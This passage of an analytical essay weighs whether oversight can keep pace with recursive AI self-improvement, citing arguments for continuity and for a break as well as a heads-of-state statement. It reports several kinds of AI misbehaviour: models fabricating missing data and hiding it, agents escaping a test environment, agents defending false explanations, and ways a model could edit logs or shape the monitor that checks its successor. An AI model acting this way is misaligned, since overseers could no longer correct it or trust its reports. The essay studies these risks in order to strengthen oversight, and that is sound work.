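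The proof does not support such a general conclusion. To get from one program to any other, it swaps in an evaluator that accepts everything. It then uses two modifiers chosen for the purpose. The first goes through every possible text until it has stored the desired program, and the second outputs that program. But by the paper's definition, a program follows the *M* and *V* it already has. A program whose *M* always returns the code unchanged will never turn into anything else.

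A more useful counterexample is a program whose *M* can rewrite everything except the safety rule and the machinery that makes and checks changes. If that machinery works as intended, the rule survives every round without outside help. The proof shows that being this type of program doesn't prevent a program from deleting its rules, which is much weaker than showing that every such program could delete them.

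The protection that keeps the program safe also prevents it from ever improving the machinery that improves it, so by Pu and colleagues' definition it would not be recursive at all. If its designers let it replace that machinery with anything it could prove equally safe, it would run into the Löbian obstacle. No one knows how to write such an *M* for a system whose behavior depends on billions of weights, either. Enforcing rules from outside is good engineering advice, even though the theorem doesn't establish it. A more practical argument for it, which Chen and colleagues cite, is that the inputs that influence an agent can also reach any control inside its running program.

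The paper says that human and institutional oversight is currently the only suitable external boundary. It offers no proof of this, and its own conclusion allows hardware and separate programs to serve as boundaries. The container around the Darwin Gödel Machine was one such boundary. The theorem assumes that the boundary holds, but engineers have to build one that does, and an external boundary can fail, as OpenAI found when its agents escaped from their test environment.

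Zhang and colleagues do not claim that today's models have crossed their threshold. A model has no established way to inspect or control its own weights while it runs, and the weights are far too large for it to read at once. Zhang and colleagues say that fears of runaway self-improvement may be exaggerated if some fundamental limit keeps AI systems below the threshold.

Write access is still the most practical of the four criteria, because an engineer can list a system's permissions before it runs. It also comes in degrees. India's Parliament could rewrite any clause of the constitution but could not remove the basic structure doctrine. Similarly, if an agent can edit one of three logs, somebody can find and fix the fault, but nobody may be able to notice it if the agent can also edit the other two logs, the tests and the saved copies.

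However, a list of permissions would miss one way to influence oversight. If a model writes the code or training data for the monitor that will check its successor, it can influence that monitor without exceeding its own permissions.

### Evidence

Overseers usually depend on the people they oversee for information. Auditors, for example, work mostly from a company's own books. Anthropic, as Salvaggio notes, redacted the evidence METR considered most useful, and the public has to judge the company's progress without it. If such dependence put a system beyond oversight, Lehman Brothers and most other large companies would be beyond it too.

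The inquiry into Lehman succeeded because some people there knew what had happened and had written e-mails about it. A more worrying case is a company whose staff know only what an AI system has told them. If a court ordered that company to hand over everything it had, the court would receive the same AI-written reports that the staff had read.

Those reports might be wrong. Chen and colleagues describe a test of seven leading models in situations where the only honest course was to admit that they could not complete a task. The models failed in 34.2% of cases. When the data they needed were missing, all seven made some up, and they differed only in whether they disclosed it. Removing the pressure to finish made them much less likely to hide what they had done, but they still invented the data.

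The same survey found no method for showing that a training process has not improved itself past a given threshold. An agreement to slow down would need one, because each side would want proof that the others were complying. The survey may have missed one, but only 60 of its 1,250 papers dealt with theory, limits or safety, which suggests that few researchers are looking for one.

An inspector would find it easier to measure a large training run than to track how a laboratory uses its models afterwards. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis that warns about computing power spent on running models rather than training them, especially when the models' output is used in the next round of training. This use is growing. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, writes that OpenAI reported a hundredfold rise in six months in the share of its research computing power used to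 run coding models internally.

The evidence criterion marks a real limit only when nobody has an independent source of evidence left. Companies can avoid reaching that limit by keeping records that their AI systems cannot write to and by having people repeat some of the experiments.

### Understanding

Complete and honest records don't help an overseer who can't tell what they mean. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives an example. A company sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. It was easy to read this input without realizing that, in testing, it let the tool partly "predict" what doctors had already noticed. In hospitals, the tool missed two-thirds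 of cases.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a version of the result that no procedure can certify every improvement. The result applies equally to programs that people write, so it cannot mark the point where AI self-improvement passes beyond ordinary oversight.

People can often check a result without understanding it. A proof checker can confirm every step of a proof that is too long for anyone to follow, and a set of tests can show that a program works without showing why. Chen and colleagues rank these checks by reliability, with formal proof checkers at the top and a model's evaluation of its own work at the bottom. The hardest changes to oversee are those with no good test, such as a decision about what to research next or which kinds of answer to reward in training.

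The system's explanations may not help much. The survey cites research in which AI agents found the right answer to a problem in simulated physics but defended a wrong account of the mechanism. Some of their general claims contradicted their own experimental data. A reviewer who approved the work because the answer was correct, and then relied on the explanation, would have learned something false.

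Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has written that results become harder to interpret as systems become more capable. OpenAI has also warned, in a statement that Narayanan quotes, that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement could leave people "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand."

Courts and company boards regularly decide matters that their members don't understand, by hiring experts and hearing from the other side's experts as well. This works because some people do understand the matter and have no stake in the outcome. If only AI systems could follow the research, the overseer would have to rely on AI reviewers, which may share the faults of the systems they review. For this reason, the understanding criterion is probably the most fundamental of the four, but it is also the hardest to measure, because a reviewer can begin approving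 changes she can no longer evaluate without anyone noticing.

### The case for continuity

Narayanan and Kapoor think existing institutions can do most of what is needed. Their 2025 essay compares AI with electricity, which took about 40 years to make factories much more productive because owners first had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. They expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous and regulators such as the FDA set the pace. In their view, people would stay in charge and spend a growing share of their working time controlling AI.

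The best example offered for the rate criterion is the stock market. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers. These halt trading when prices move too far too fast, without anyone having to review each trade. The comparison is encouraging, although a share price is a much clearer warning signal than anything engineers can yet measure in a self-modifying agent.

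Narayanan earlier said that RSI would probably follow the same slow pattern as other technologies, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. But in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a talk he gave in July, he said the framework holds unless a break such as RSI makes the future unlike the past. He still doubted that RSI would lead automatically to superintelligence. New medical treatments, for example, need clinical trials that can take 10 to 15 years, no matter how clever the researcher is.

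In September he went further, arguing that people don't have to check every task as long as they step in at enough points in the process and companies invest in controlling their AI. But this arrangement could fail under "full RSI", so he thinks regulators would do better to target a closed loop, in which AI builds AI without people, than to limit computing power.

OpenAI's loss of control over its agents tested this view. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) argues that the incidents support continuity, because the agents misbehaved in public view while they were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from able to cause serious harm. Society got a warning and reacted fiercely. Kapoor and Narayanan admit, however, that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies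 would take basic precautions. By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, were calling institutions an important source of stability that also needs serious reform.

The incidents support continuity less strongly than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest, because an agent that concealed its actions well would not have appeared among the known cases.

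### The case for a break

The journalist Kelsey Piper argues that the leading companies are planning to lose oversight. OpenAI and Anthropic intend to hand most AI research to AI, and there isn't enough human attention to monitor all the agents involved. She describes a research chief who reads a report on the next generation of models, written by an AI that nobody fully trusts, and receives another before she has finished. According to the report, work that once took two years now takes two weeks. In this future all four criteria could be met together, and each problem would worsen the others. For example, a chief who is short of time relies more on summaries, which leaves her less able to judge their contents.

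Piper adds that people could adapt if models improved by one noticeable step a year, because there would be time to change course and make laws. The usual reply is that something will slow the process down. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that shortages of training data would delay an explosion but not stop it. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects automated research to compress so much progress into one year that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind about this in about three months, which suggests that the evidence is either changing quickly or still unsettled.

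Yudkowsky's case for a break relies less on speed. It rests partly on his reply to Hanson that an AI system could work on the part of itself that does the designing. Even if the improvement stopped after five generations, the fifth might be far more capable than anyone who had to oversee it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares add that engineers would have to develop their methods of control on weaker systems, and might not survive a mistake with the first one strong enough to defeat them. This argument directly challenges continuity, because institutions usually learn from failures, as regulators did from Lehman's.

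It depends on a sudden jump from systems that people can correct to one that they can't. The gradual progress of 2026, with its many small failures, is some evidence against such a jump, but the methods that stopped those agents might not stop much more capable ones.

The two sides now disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Narayanan and Piper both see the danger in research that runs without people, and Anthropic itself says that full RSI might increase the risk of humans losing control. They differ mainly over how soon this could happen and whether the rest of the world would slow it down. Piper has the stronger argument on the second point. Clinical trials and factory layouts limit how fast AI changes medicine or manufacturing, but they don't limit how fast agents rewrite software inside a data center. She is less convincing in assuming that companies will go on accepting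 reports faster than anyone can read them. Companies could delay the next model, and governments could require them to.

### What heads of state have proposed

In September 2026, 22 leaders and ministers signed a joint statement, which appears in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore and the president of the European Commission, but nobody from the United States or China. The statement asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model, with independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to share reports of serious incidents.

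For the moment when AI passes a capability threshold, the statement proposes only that UN member states "explore creating an international institution" to bring governments together, set standards, and help countries verify what others are doing. It doesn't define the threshold or propose giving the institution the power to stop a company or order it to undo a change.

Testing before deployment would also come too late for some of the most important changes, because a company can use a model to build its successor long before releasing either. The governments could meet only after someone told them that the threshold had been crossed, and at present that would probably be the company that crossed it.
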